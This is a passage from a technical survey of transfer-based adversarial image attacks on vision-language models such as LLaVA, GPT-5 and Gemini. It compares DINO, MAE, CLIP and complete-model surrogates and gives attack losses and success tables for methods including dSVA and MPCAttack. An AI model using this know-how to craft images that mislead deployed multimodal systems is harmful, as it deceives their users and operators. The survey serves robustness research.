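What counts as an error in the surrogates also depends on the victim model. Suppose that all CLIP encoders respond too strongly to the same faint pattern. This shared quirk helps an attack on LLaVA, which contains a CLIP encoder. If the victim's encoder lacks the quirk, however, it is an error, and adding more CLIP encoders to the ensemble cannot average it out because they all share it.

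Adding surrogates from another family could reduce the variance that remains in a very large ensemble. If half the ensemble comes from a second family, with correlation ρ within each family and a lower correlation τ between them, the remaining variance is (ρ + τ)/2 instead of ρ. With ρ = 0.6 and τ = 0.2, that is 0.4. Encoders from the first family alone cannot go below 0.6, however many are used. The second family must carry the useful part equally well, because a surrogate that transfers badly to the victim would dilute it. The 2026 successors of M-Attack and FOA-Attack mix families in this way, as does O-Attack, but whether the mixture helps depends first on how well encoders trained without captions transfer on their own.

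## 2025–2026: DINO and MAE encoders as surrogates

Most evidence on how well adversarial images transfer from DINO or MAE alone comes from image-only victim models. The few results on vision-language models are more relevant here but harder to interpret.

### Structure and texture

DINO mostly learns shapes and layout, while MAE mostly learns local texture. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds an attack called dSVA around this difference. A classifier probably relies on both kinds of feature, so a perturbation that disturbs both should fool more classifiers than one that disturbs only one of them.

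dSVA trains a generator, a network that turns an image into its altered copy in a single pass. To see what the generator learns to disturb, it helps to know that each transformer layer computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. The layer compares a patch's query with the keys of the other patches to decide how much of their values to mix in. dSVA disturbs the keys k of DINO and the queries q of MAE, both at the next-to-last layer:

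$$\min_{G}\ \lambda\cos\big(k(x),\,k(x')\big)+(1-\lambda)\cos\big(q(x),\,q(x')\big),\qquad x'=G(x)$$

G is the generator, and the attack clips its output to the perturbation budget. The attack uses only DINO when λ = 1 and only MAE when λ = 0. The full loss also gives more weight to the patches that receive the most attention.

The DINO and MAE encoders are both ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet, so comparing them keeps the architecture and pretraining images fixed, which few comparisons of surrogates do. Wu and colleagues left out DINOv2 because its training set is much larger.

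The victims were 12 ImageNet classifiers: six convolutional networks, five transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The perturbation budget was 10/255. The table averages the published success rates on 1,000 photographs. It also includes two earlier generator-based attacks, CDA and BIA, with a supervised ViT-B/16 as the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | MLP-Mixer | All 12 |
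|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | dSVA | 78.8% | 45.9% | 78.8% | 65.1% |
| MAE | dSVA | 83.4% | 48.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| DINO and MAE | dSVA | 91.7% | 63.6% | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| Supervised ViT | CDA | 84.7% | 63.6% | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| Supervised ViT | BIA | 34.5% | 13.2% | 40.7% | 26.1% |

DINO and MAE nearly tied on average, but each was the better surrogate against six of the 12 victim models. MAE led by 20 points against ResNet-50, while DINO led by 22 against the MLP-Mixer. Attacking both encoders at once beat the better single encoder against every victim, by almost 10 points on average.

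This result is expected from the argument about structure and texture, but also from any ensemble, since two surrogates usually beat one. Wu and colleagues did not test two DINO encoders together, or two MAE encoders, so their experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from mixing objectives. They found the best results with λ near 0.5, but two surrogates with the same objective and partly independent errors would probably also do best when weighted about equally.

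Victims hardened by training on adversarial images provide better evidence for the argument. Against six of these, DINO alone succeeded 63.1% of the time, MAE alone 46.3%, and the pair 73.3%. Against eight models with stronger defences, and with a larger budget of 16/255, DINO alone succeeded 19.1% of the time, MAE alone 13.8%, and the pair 18.2%. Hardening makes a classifier rely less on fragile patterns, which are likely to be found in fine texture. A perturbation that mainly disturbs texture should therefore lose more of its effect than one that disturbs shapes. Adding MAE made the attack slightly worse in the second test, so an extra objective doesn't help against every victim.

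Wu and colleagues also conclude that supervised surrogates limit attacks on vision transformers. With dSVA's loss, DINO and MAE each outperformed the supervised ViT against every victim. But the supervised ViT's success rate depended heavily on the attack. It was 26.1% with BIA and 75.6% with CDA, which is about 10 points higher than DINO or MAE alone reached with dSVA. The comparison under dSVA's loss also favours DINO and MAE, because Wu and colleagues designed the attack around them, and the one under CDA may favour the supervised ViT, which learned the same task as the victims.

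In 2023, Li and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred poorly between encoders with different objectives, but the images dSVA made using DINO and MAE fooled ordinary classifiers about two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues attacked each encoder through a classification layer, while dSVA attacks internal features and trains its generator on all of ImageNet. Models with different objectives apparently share weaknesses that an attack aimed at a label may miss.

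### Transfer among 18 self-supervised encoders

Transfer looks much worse in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov et al., 2025). Pulfer and colleagues tested how well attacks transferred among 18 self-supervised vision transformers. Besides DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, these included iBOT and MSN, which add hidden patches to DINO's student-teacher scheme, and I-JEPA, which predicts an encoder's representation of the hidden parts of an image rather than their pixels. All but the four DINOv2 models were trained on ImageNet. To create victim models, the researchers trained a classification layer and a segmentation layer on top of each encoder.

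Their attack is a feature loss with one correction. They first compute the average μ of the encoder's output over many images and subtract it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\big)$$

The correction is needed when all of an encoder's output vectors point in roughly the same direction. Suppose two images have the outputs (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine similarity of these outputs is 0.98, so they look almost identical. If the average output is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine similarity becomes −1. For the base-size MAE, the correction lowered accuracy on attacked images from 9.2% to 6.2%, the largest change among four encoders of that size.

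On the encoder used to compute it, this attack did nearly as much damage as attacks aimed directly at the classification or segmentation layer. But it rarely transferred to other encoders, and Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern in when it did. Transfer was somewhat more likely between two sizes of the same kind of encoder, but still unreliable. Most of these encoders are transformers trained on ImageNet, so sharing an architecture and a training dataset is not enough for this attack to transfer.

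Adversarial images computed on other encoders transferred most easily to DINO and MSN. Pulfer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which classifiers built on DINO were no more secure than supervised ones, so training without labels does not by itself protect a model.

The attack was weak compared with those in the other studies. Its root-mean-square change was about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale, a quarter of what dSVA's budget allows. In a further test, Pulfer and colleagues raised this to about 6.4 and tried better optimisers, with a base-size iBOT as the surrogate. The table gives the victims' classification accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The first row comes from a separate test of the same encoders.

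| Attack on iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| With momentum | 50.5% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| With random image transformations | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

DINOv2 lost 5 points of accuracy with plain gradient descent and 51 with random transformations. The poor transfer in the main experiment therefore reflects the attack at least as much as the encoders.

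DINOv2 was the hardest of the three models to fool under every attack, although its objective is the closest to the surrogate's. It combines DINO's loss with iBOT's hidden-patch objective. MSN and MAE have objectives that differ more from iBOT's, but they were trained on the same images as iBOT. This suggests that shared training data can matter more than a shared objective. The evidence is weak, however, because DINOv2 is also the most accurate of the three and uses a different patch size.

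### Why MAE can look like a poor surrogate

For MAE and I-JEPA, the feature attack did much worse overall than attacks aimed at the classification or segmentation layer. But on the base-size MAE itself, the two kinds of attack left classification accuracy at 6.2% and 5.9%. The weakness must therefore come from the larger models, from segmentation or from transfer.

MAE's training may explain this. The linear probe showed that category information is hard to extract from MAE's output. An attack can change that output a lot in ways related more to colour or position than to what the picture shows. The loss then measures a large change, but the attack may barely affect a victim model that depends on recognising objects.

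The dSVA experiments fit this explanation. When Wu and colleagues attacked the layer's output instead of its queries, keys or values, transfer got worse for both encoders, especially MAE. They explain which choices worked best by comparing DINO's student to a query and its teacher to a key. That comparison is doubtful because the student and teacher each compute their own queries and keys, so it is safer to treat the choices as the result of trial and error.

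Transfer also depends on which layer is attacked. For both encoders, it tended to improve with depth but dropped at the last layer, which Wu and colleagues attribute to that layer's specialisation in the pretraining task. Pulfer and colleagues, who created and tested their attacks on the same small DINOv2, found that attacking the last layers worked best and attacking the middle layers worked worst. An attacker who picks the layer that works best on the surrogate may therefore pick one that transfers less well. Tests that attack only the final output probably underestimate MAE as a surrogate.

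### Swapping the surrogate against LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues directly compared four surrogates by using each to attack the vision-language model LLaVA. One of the surrogates, CLIP ViT-L/14, is LLaVA's own encoder. The perturbation budget was 8/255. They used a judge model to check whether LLaVA's caption still fitted the original image.

| Surrogate | Image features only | Image against caption | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
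|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (matched) | 38.4% | 41.8% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21.0% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 24.6% | 19.8% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 16.4% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 19.6% |

The first attack is the feature attack from the study of Google's Bard. The second moves the image's vector away from its caption's vector, and the fourth, the group's own method, also uses the caption. The first column gives the fairest comparison because its attack uses only the image, and DINOv2 has no text encoder.

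It also avoids a likely error in the table. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the second and third attacks have the same success rate and the same six similarity scores to the last digit. Somebody probably copied one set of results over the other, and the table doesn't show which set is correct.

In the first column, replacing LLaVA's own encoder with a smaller CLIP as the surrogate reduces transfer by 17 points. The two contrastive encoders that LLaVA doesn't use average 22.8%, about 16 points below its own encoder, and DINOv2 is another 6 points lower. Using a surrogate other than LLaVA's own encoder thus seems to reduce transfer more than twice as much as switching from contrastive to self-supervised pretraining.

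However, these rates include captions that would have failed without any attack. The judge may reject a caption because LLaVA described the picture badly, and Zhang and colleagues give no failure rate for captions of unaltered images. They do measure how similar the captions are to the images, using five CLIP models. The average similarity is 0.3151 for unaltered images and between 0.3161 and 0.3175 for the four attacks from DINOv2, so by this measure the attacks did not make the captions worse.

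Another attack, borrowed from work on classifiers, also left the similarity unchanged (0.3153), even with the matched encoder as its surrogate. The judge still rejected 17.6% of its captions, so the failure rate without an attack may be around 15%, though this is a rough guess. If the rate is that high, the image-only attack raises it by about 23 points with the matched encoder, 10 with SigLIP, 6 with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 1 with DINOv2. DINOv2 would then be useless here rather than somewhat weaker, and the unmatched contrastive encoders would also be weak.

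The verdicts are also a little noisy. When Zhang and colleagues gave 100 examples to four judge models, all four agreed on 82. With 1,000 images, two rates could differ by 3 or 4 points by chance, so the 3.6-point gap between SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between DINOv2 and the average of those two is probably real, especially as DINOv2 comes last under all four attacks.

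### What a matched encoder is worth

The 17-point loss is not due only to the surrogate no longer matching LLaVA's encoder, because CLIP ViT-L/14 is also much larger than CLIP ViT-B/16. In FOA-Attack's tests, moving from a ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-g/14 raised the success of a targeted attack on LLaVA by about 15 points, even though neither encoder is LLaVA's own. Size could therefore explain a good part of the 17 points. A cleaner test would use a second ViT-L/14 that has CLIP's objective but different weights.

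Attacking the victim's own encoder can still do severe damage. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, through its SigLIP encoder, without running its language model. With pixel changes averaging about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale, the caption score (CIDEr) fell from 131.4 to 16.4, and accuracy on questions with answers other than a number or yes or no fell from 76.9% to 41.6%. Changes of the same size had rarely transferred between self-supervised encoders.

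Many developers retrain the public encoders they use in their products, so an attacker's surrogate may match the product's encoder only partially. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet classification with two kinds of retraining. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains small additions to some of them. The attack used the original public encoder. The table gives accuracy on ten easy categories, and the first column shows accuracy on unaltered images before any fine-tuning.

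| Encoder | Unaltered images | Attacked, no fine-tuning | Attacked, after LoRA | Attacked, after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.5% | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 71.5% | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 85.8% | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

The victims were almost as vulnerable after LoRA as before, but the attack had little visible effect after full fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence that full fine-tuning works as a defence, because the same attack was weak and rarely transferred between encoders. Hu and colleagues used a stronger attack with a larger budget and found that a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet remained an excellent surrogate for systems containing the original kind of encoder. How much a matched encoder helps probably depends on both the amount of retraining and the strength of the attack.

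Transfer also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues tested the victim models on classifying small images into ten categories, with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate for VT-Attack. The table shows error rates and the approximate share of correct answers that the attack removed.

| Victim | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo (matched) | 54.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
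| BLIP-2 | 28.4% | 82.8% | 76% |
| LLaVA (matched) | 7.2% | 64.2% | 61% |
| InternVL3 | 17.2% | 61.8% | 54% |
| Kimi-VL | 13.4% | 53.0% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.6% | 47.0% | 41% |

BLIP-2 lost more of its correct answers than LLaVA did, although its encoder is a different member of the CLIP family. The three victims known to contain a CLIP-type encoder lost the most, which fits the idea that a shared objective helps attacks transfer. However, three of the victims are newer models and may be better at recognising images damaged by an attack.

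Zhang and colleagues also asked the victims to read text in images, but those results provide little evidence about matching. Kimi-VL's error rate rose from 8.0% to between 51% and 56% under every attack, and Qwen2.5-VL showed a similar pattern. Since weak attacks did about as much harm as strong ones, something other than the choice of attack probably contributed. Shrinking the pictures to fit the surrogate may have made small text unreadable.

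### How much of DINOv2's weakness comes from its objective

DINOv2-B is about the same size as CLIP ViT-B/16, so size probably doesn't explain its lower success against LLaVA. But the two encoders differ in training data, patch size and objective. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million selected images without captions, while CLIP ViT-B/16 was trained on the same captioned images as LLaVA's encoder. The difference in objective could explain the result, but the training data CLIP ViT-B/16 shares with LLaVA's encoder would also explain it.

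LLaVA is also only one victim model, and it uses CLIP as its image encoder. The ranking of surrogates could easily reverse against a vision-language model built on DINO, such as the copy of LLaVA that Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained. One reason to expect this is that adversarial images made with encoders trained without labels or text transferred well to ImageNet classifiers once the attack suited those encoders.

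*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses DINOv2 in an ensemble with two CLIP encoders. Even when DINOv2 alone rarely fools a victim model, it can improve the combined perturbation if its errors differ from CLIP's.

There is not even this much evidence for MAE. Zhang and colleagues did not use it as a surrogate, and Wu and colleagues tested it only against classifiers. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, but only through PaliGemma's own encoder. MAE nearly tied with DINO against ordinary classifiers, which suggests that it is worth testing against vision-language models, but its poor results against hardened classifiers are a reason for caution. Such a test should attack MAE's queries as well as its final output, because if an attack with the usual feature loss failed, the cause could be the loss rather than the encoder.

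## Captioning models and complete vision-language models as surrogates, 2023–2026

Vision-language models generate text about images, so a surrogate that does the same seems a natural choice. "Captioning surrogate" can mean an encoder pretrained by captioning, such as CapPa, an encoder taken from a finished vision-language model, or the complete model, attacked through the text it generates. Only a comparison between encoders like CapPa and CLIP tests the effect of the pretraining objective, because extracted encoders have often had extra training and an attack on a complete model uses a different loss.

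### Encoders pretrained by captioning

CapPa would allow an unusually well-controlled test of the pretraining objective, because Tschannen and colleagues also retrained a CLIP model on the same data. An attacker could compute adversarial images on both models and send them to a model with another contrastive encoder, such as LLaVA. The retrained CLIP's images should transfer better than CapPa's if a shared objective drives transfer, and about equally well if the training data matters more.

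The choice of attack loss could make a comparison of CLIP and CapPa as surrogates unfair. CLIP's training compares one summary vector per image with one per caption, so a cosine loss on the image vector suits CLIP. CapPa's decoder takes the patch vectors as input, so the comparison should also include attacks on those vectors.

None of the surrogates compared by Zhang and colleagues or by Zhao and colleagues learned by captioning alone, so neither study shows how well CapPa or AIMv2 would work as a surrogate. BLIP comes closest, since its training combines captioning with matching images to text, but Zhao and colleagues don't report transfer separately for each surrogate.

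Results with AIMv2 would be harder to interpret than results with CapPa. AIMv2's decoder generates image patches as well as text, so any difference from CLIP could come from the image-generation part of the objective.

### Encoders taken out of finished models

Extracting the encoder from a vision-language model gains an attacker nothing if the developers never changed it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes the standard LLaVA recipe, which trains the projector in the first stage and the projector and language model in the second. Neither stage changes the encoder, so an attacker who extracts it gets the public CLIP ViT-L/14.

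Other developers retrain the encoder along with the rest. The loss at that stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t}\log P\big(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x,\,p\big)$$

where x is the image, p the prompt and $y_t$ the t-th word of the correct answer. This is the captioning loss with a prompt added, so an encoder that started out contrastive may have had a good deal of captioning-style training by the time it is finished. If such an encoder turns out to be a good surrogate (InternVL3 has served as one), the credit could go to its starting weights, its later training or its data.

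Attacking an extracted encoder also takes little time. Zhao and colleagues needed about 0.86 seconds per image with BLIP-2's encoder and 0.59 with CLIP ViT-B/32. On BLIP-2's encoder, the image-to-image loss raised the images' similarity to the target sentence from 0.037 to 0.294, close to the 0.302 scored by pictures generated from that sentence. These similarities were measured on the surrogate, so they don't show that the images transfer.

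### Attacking a complete model through its text

When the surrogate is the complete model, the attacker can use its training loss directly. An untargeted attack changes the pixels to raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ for the correct text, and a targeted attack changes them to lower it for a sentence the attacker has chosen. For example, if the correct caption contains "dog" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, the word adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the attack lowers the probability to 0.01, the word adds about 4.6.

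This loss has an obvious attraction. A feature loss can waste effort on changes that the language model ignores, while a text loss only rewards changes that reach the output. But they have to reach the *surrogate's* output, and the gradient shows why that is a problem. For an encoder f and a projector M, it is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = J_f^{\top}\,J_M^{\top}\,g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient with respect to the language model's visual input, and $J_f$ and $J_M$ are the Jacobians of the encoder and the projector, which describe how each output changes with each input. The language model determines which change to its input would do the most harm, and the surrogate's projector and encoder convert that into a change to the pixels. A victim with a different encoder may barely respond to this pixel change, even if it has the same language model.

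In the earlier two-pixel example, the attack raises the encoder's second output to 1 in the surrogate but only to 0.1 in the victim. Suppose both have the same language model, which generates text that mentions a dog as long as the second output is below 0.5. The attack then removes the dog from the surrogate's text but not from the victim's.

On Google's Bard, the text attack by Dong and colleagues succeeded less often than their embedding attack (10% against 22%). This is only weak evidence against the text loss, because the two attacks also used different surrogates.

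In a broader test, Zhang and colleagues took an attack that Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein had designed for models whose weights the attacker has, computed the adversarial images on a complete BLIP-2, and tested them on other models. The table compares this attack's success on captions with that of two attacks that use CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, all with a budget of 8/255.

| Victim | Complete BLIP-2, text loss | CLIP, image features only | CLIP, Grounding-Driven Attack |
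|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 84.4% | 26.0% | 38.6% |
| OpenFlamingo | 59.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | 28.4% | 38.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 25.0% | 39.0% |
| Kimi-VL | 23.2% | 23.0% | 33.2% |
| InternVL3 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 41.2% |

The 84.4% success rate was measured on the surrogate itself, and most of that success does not transfer to other models. Some of the success that does transfer is probably not caused by the attack. The weakest attack in the study succeeded on 17.4% of images against Kimi-VL, so the judge probably rejects up to about that share of Kimi-VL's captions even without an attack. Subtracting the full 17.4 points leaves a gain on Kimi-VL of about 6 points for the text attack and about 16 for the Grounding-Driven Attack.

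LLaVA and OpenFlamingo contain the CLIP surrogate, which gives the CLIP attacks an advantage. On Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and InternVL3, which are not known to contain any of the surrogates, the text attack and the image-only attack perform about equally, averaging 24.3% and 24.1%. The Grounding-Driven Attack averages 37.8% with the same CLIP surrogate, so its lead over BLIP-2 seems to come from a better loss rather than a better surrogate.

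The LLaVA results support the same conclusion if the encoder that LLaVA itself uses is excluded. The image-only attack did slightly worse with the two contrastive encoders that LLaVA doesn't use than with BLIP-2, which reached 28.4%.

The text attack did worse on the ten-category classification task. Over the seven victims other than BLIP-2, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, the average error rate was 15.9% on unaltered images, 31.8% with the text attack, 42.0% with the image-only attack and 57.4% with the Grounding-Driven Attack. On BLIP-2, the Grounding-Driven Attack caused slightly more errors than the text attack (84.0% and 82.8%), although it never used BLIP-2's weights. The text attack may have done poorly because a text loss depends on a particular prompt and answer, while a feature loss damages the representation that the model uses for every question.

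These comparisons change the encoder and the loss together. Running a feature loss on BLIP-2's encoder would keep the encoder fixed, so any remaining difference would come from the text-based loss.

### Four copies of LLaVA with different encoders

Malik and colleagues built four versions of LLaVA that all started from the same language model, Vicuna-7B, but have different image encoders. One uses ordinary CLIP. Another uses FARE, a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on attacked images with its output kept close to the original CLIP's. The other two use AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two sizes of encoder from a separate family. These were trained on attacked images throughout, first to match web images with captions and then to classify ImageNet images.

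The researchers attacked each copy through its text output and tested the images on all four. They call this an ensemble attack because it runs in several stages and uses several reference captions or answers, but it attacks only one surrogate at a time. The first table gives CIDEr caption scores on COCO photographs at a budget of 8/255. Each column is a victim, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

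| Surrogate | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

The second gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about images (VQAv2).

| Surrogate | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
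|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.7 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| CLIP | 32.8 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| FARE | 44.5 | 22.6 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| AdvXL-H | 73.5 | 62.6 | 30.4 | 62.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 70.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 35.3 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder largely determines transfer, which is high among the CLIP-based models, strong between the two AdvXL models, and limited between the two groups. Their tables support this only in part. Images from the FARE copy lowered the CLIP copy's caption score by 82 points, but transfer in the other direction lowered the score by only 4. Images from AdvXL-H lowered FARE's caption score more (21 points) than AdvXL-G's (15 points). In question answering, images from the AdvXL models harmed each other slightly more than they harmed the CLIP group, but the differences are only 1 or 2 points, which is weak evidence with about 500 images.

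The encoders' robustness explains the pattern better. Robustness, measured by how much of the caption score survives a direct attack, is lowest for CLIP, higher for FARE and highest for the two AdvXL models. In all five pairs of encoders with clearly unequal robustness, and on both tasks, adversarial images transfer better from the more robust encoder to the less robust one than in the other direction.

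That makes sense if hardened encoders no longer rely on fragile patterns. An attack on plain CLIP can exploit patterns that hardened encoders ignore, whereas an attack on a hardened encoder has to change more robust features, which plain CLIP probably uses too. Similarly, in the 2023 experiments by Li and colleagues, features that survived an attack were useful under every training objective.

Transfer still depends heavily on how closely the surrogate is related to the victim's encoder. The AdvXL encoders are more robust than FARE, yet their images lower the CLIP copy's score by only 13 to 15 points, compared with 82 for FARE's. FARE is closely related to the victim's encoder because it started from CLIP's weights and learned to imitate CLIP's output.

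The study's groups don't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because all four encoders learned to match images with text at some stage. Three of the four were also hardened, so the low transfer to them may be weak evidence about the ordinary encoders in most products.

Malik and colleagues also tested transfer from several surrogates at once, computing adversarial images on ViT-L/14, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and SigLIP encoders with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 50 steps. They asked versions of LLaVA with different encoders to describe 100 of these images and used GPT-4 to check whether each description identified the main object. The versions with AdvXLCLIP encoders, which had the same adversarial training on captioned images but no ImageNet stage, were 10–12% more accurate than the closest adversarially trained alternatives.

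AdvXLCLIP has a contrastive objective, as do at least most of the surrogates, so sharing this type of objective does not by itself make a victim easy to attack. Its advantage over the study's main hardened alternatives, FARE and a similar encoder called Sim-CLIP, may come from better hardening. But both alternatives are derived from CLIP, and the attack may have used the original CLIP model as a surrogate, which could also explain the difference.

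### How much the language model contributes

Malik and colleagues infer that sharing a language model does little for transfer. Their results are consistent with this, since adversarial images made with the CLIP copy lowered the two AdvXL copies' scores by less than one point on either task. However, each copy had its own projector and was fully fine-tuned separately, so the final language models were related but not identical. They also never paired one encoder with two different language models, which would be necessary to measure the language model's contribution.

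Their experiments on defences provide better evidence that the main weakness is in the encoder. When they trained LLaVA's projector and language model on attacked images but left the CLIP encoder frozen, the average caption score under attack stayed near zero, and the score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Replacing CLIP with an AdvXLCLIP encoder of the same size raised the score under attack from 1.1 to 41.6. Adding adversarial training of the language side raised scores by only a further 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 points on questions.

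Adding a second, more robust encoder didn't help much either. In a version of LLaVA with both CLIP and AdvXL-G, an attack on the complete model cut the COCO caption score to 10.9, compared with 8.4 for CLIP alone and 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone. Apparently the language model could not compensate by using the encoder that still worked.

Text attacks also do much of their damage to the visual features. In the CLIP-based LLaVA, the features of clean and attacked images had a cosine similarity of 0.53 after the projector. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised it to 0.71 and restored much of the model's performance. A perturbation that random noise can disrupt may well fail on another encoder too. If so, text attacks may transfer badly partly because they lack the robustness to small changes that M-Attack gets from random crops. Using such crops when attacking a complete model might make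 it a much better surrogate.

Other results show that text can help an attack. When Zhang and colleagues compared only image features, their attack succeeded on 39.0% of images against LLaVA and 25.0% against Qwen2.5-VL. Adding a term that moves the image away from its caption raised these rates to 44.2% and 30.0%. The added term uses CLIP's text encoder, so the attack did not need a language model.

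Zhao and colleagues added a step to their attack that queries the victim and uses its answers, and this helped even against LLaVA. This step isn't transfer, because it requires repeated access to the victim, but the result suggests that text attacks do poorly because they use another model's text rather than because they use text at all.

Two results would contradict the view that the language side adds little to transfer. The first is that a complete model works better as a surrogate than its own encoder against victims with other encoders, given the same budget and the same random crops. The second would require four models that combine two encoders with two language models. An attacker would compute adversarial images through the text output of one model and test them on the two models that have the other encoder. If the attack succeeds clearly more often on the one that shares the surrogate's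 language model, the language model contributes to transfer.

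## 2026: mixing training objectives against adding more models

By 2026, FOA-Attack, which uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates, had become the main baseline for new attacks. MPCAttack, presented at CVPR 2026, adds surrogates trained with other objectives. O-Attack, from later that year, keeps the three CLIP encoders but changes how the attack uses them. Both outperform FOA-Attack by a wide margin, so it is hard to attribute MPCAttack's gain to the mixture of objectives alone.

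### Three kinds of encoder in one loss

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that a perturbation computed on one kind of encoder overfits to what that kind of encoder represents. Their attack, MPCAttack, therefore uses five surrogates: FOA-Attack's three types of CLIP encoder, the image encoder of InternVL3-1B (a small, complete vision-language model) and a base-size DINOv2. It runs for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

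InternVL3-1B also writes a caption for the original image and one for the target image. CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the attack mixes it with the vector of the image itself, 40% caption to 60% image. It then scales the vectors from CLIP, InternVL3 and DINOv2 to length 1 and joins them end to end:

$$z = \left[\frac{z^{\text{CLIP}}}{\|z^{\text{CLIP}}\|},\ \frac{z^{\text{InternVL}}}{\|z^{\text{InternVL}}\|},\ \frac{z^{\text{DINO}}}{\|z^{\text{DINO}}\|}\right]$$

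Let $s_t$ be the cosine between the joined vectors of the altered image and the target, and $s_o$ the cosine between those of the altered image and the original. The attack minimises a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\omega s_t/\tau}}{e^{s_t/\tau}+e^{s_o/\tau}}$$

with τ = 0.2 and ω = 2. This moves the altered image towards the target and away from the original. (The printed formula divides by ω instead of multiplying. With ω = 2, that version would stop pulling towards the target as soon as $s_t$ passed $s_o$. The version above fits the paper's own tests, in which ω = 0.5 cut targeted success to about 26% but left untargeted success at 94%.)

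The joined loss gives CLIP, InternVL3 and DINOv2 fixed, equal weights, although Li and colleagues say that it adaptively balances the different kinds of encoder. Each of the three parts has length 1, so the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the three separate cosines. If the altered image has a cosine with the target of 0.8 in CLIP, 0.5 in InternVL3 and 0.2 in DINOv2, then $s_t$ is 0.5, and raising any one of the three cosines by 0.1 raises $s_t$ by about 0.033. Li and colleagues don't specify how the attack merges the three CLIP vectors, but the weights of the three parts stay fixed however it does so.

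The loss adapts the balance between target and original during the attack. If $s_t$ is 0.2 and $s_o$ is 1 early in the attack, the pull towards the target is about twice as strong as the push away from the original. Once $s_t$ reaches 0.8 and $s_o$ drops to 0.4, the pull is more than nine times as strong. This adaptation could be useful, but it would work equally well with CLIP encoders alone.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, MPCAttack's targeted images succeeded 63.3% of the time against four open models, compared with 48.6% for FOA-Attack. The success threshold was 0.5, as in FOA-Attack's own tests. Against GPT-5 the rates were 88.0% and 69.3%, and against Gemini 2.0 they were 78.9% and 50.4%. The difference was small against Claude 3.5 (8.2% and 7.3%).

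### What the added encoders contributed

Li and colleagues removed each kind of surrogate in turn. Every removal weakened the attack, and removing CLIP weakened it most. They plausibly attribute this to CLIP's close resemblance to the encoders inside vision-language models. But removing CLIP takes away three of the five encoders, along with the text encoder that processes the captions, while removing DINOv2 takes away one encoder. The test therefore doesn't show that a CLIP encoder contributes more to the attack than a DINOv2 encoder.

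They also swapped surrogates within each kind, keeping the number of encoders the same. Transfer fell when three SigLIP 2 encoders replaced the three CLIP encoders, although both families are trained contrastively. The training data may matter here, since one of the victims, LLaVA-1.5, contains a CLIP encoder that OpenAI trained on the same images as two of the CLIP surrogates.

InternVL3-2B worked better than InternVL3-1B. The larger model might supply a better encoder, better captions or both. Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 made little difference, even though DINOv3 was trained on about twelve times as many images. If DINO's contribution depended mainly on the number of web images used in training, the change would probably have been larger.

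The most informative test adds the extra surrogates to M-Attack and FOA-Attack while keeping each attack's own loss. The table gives targeted success rates.

| Attack | Surrogates | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5 | GLM-4.1V | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
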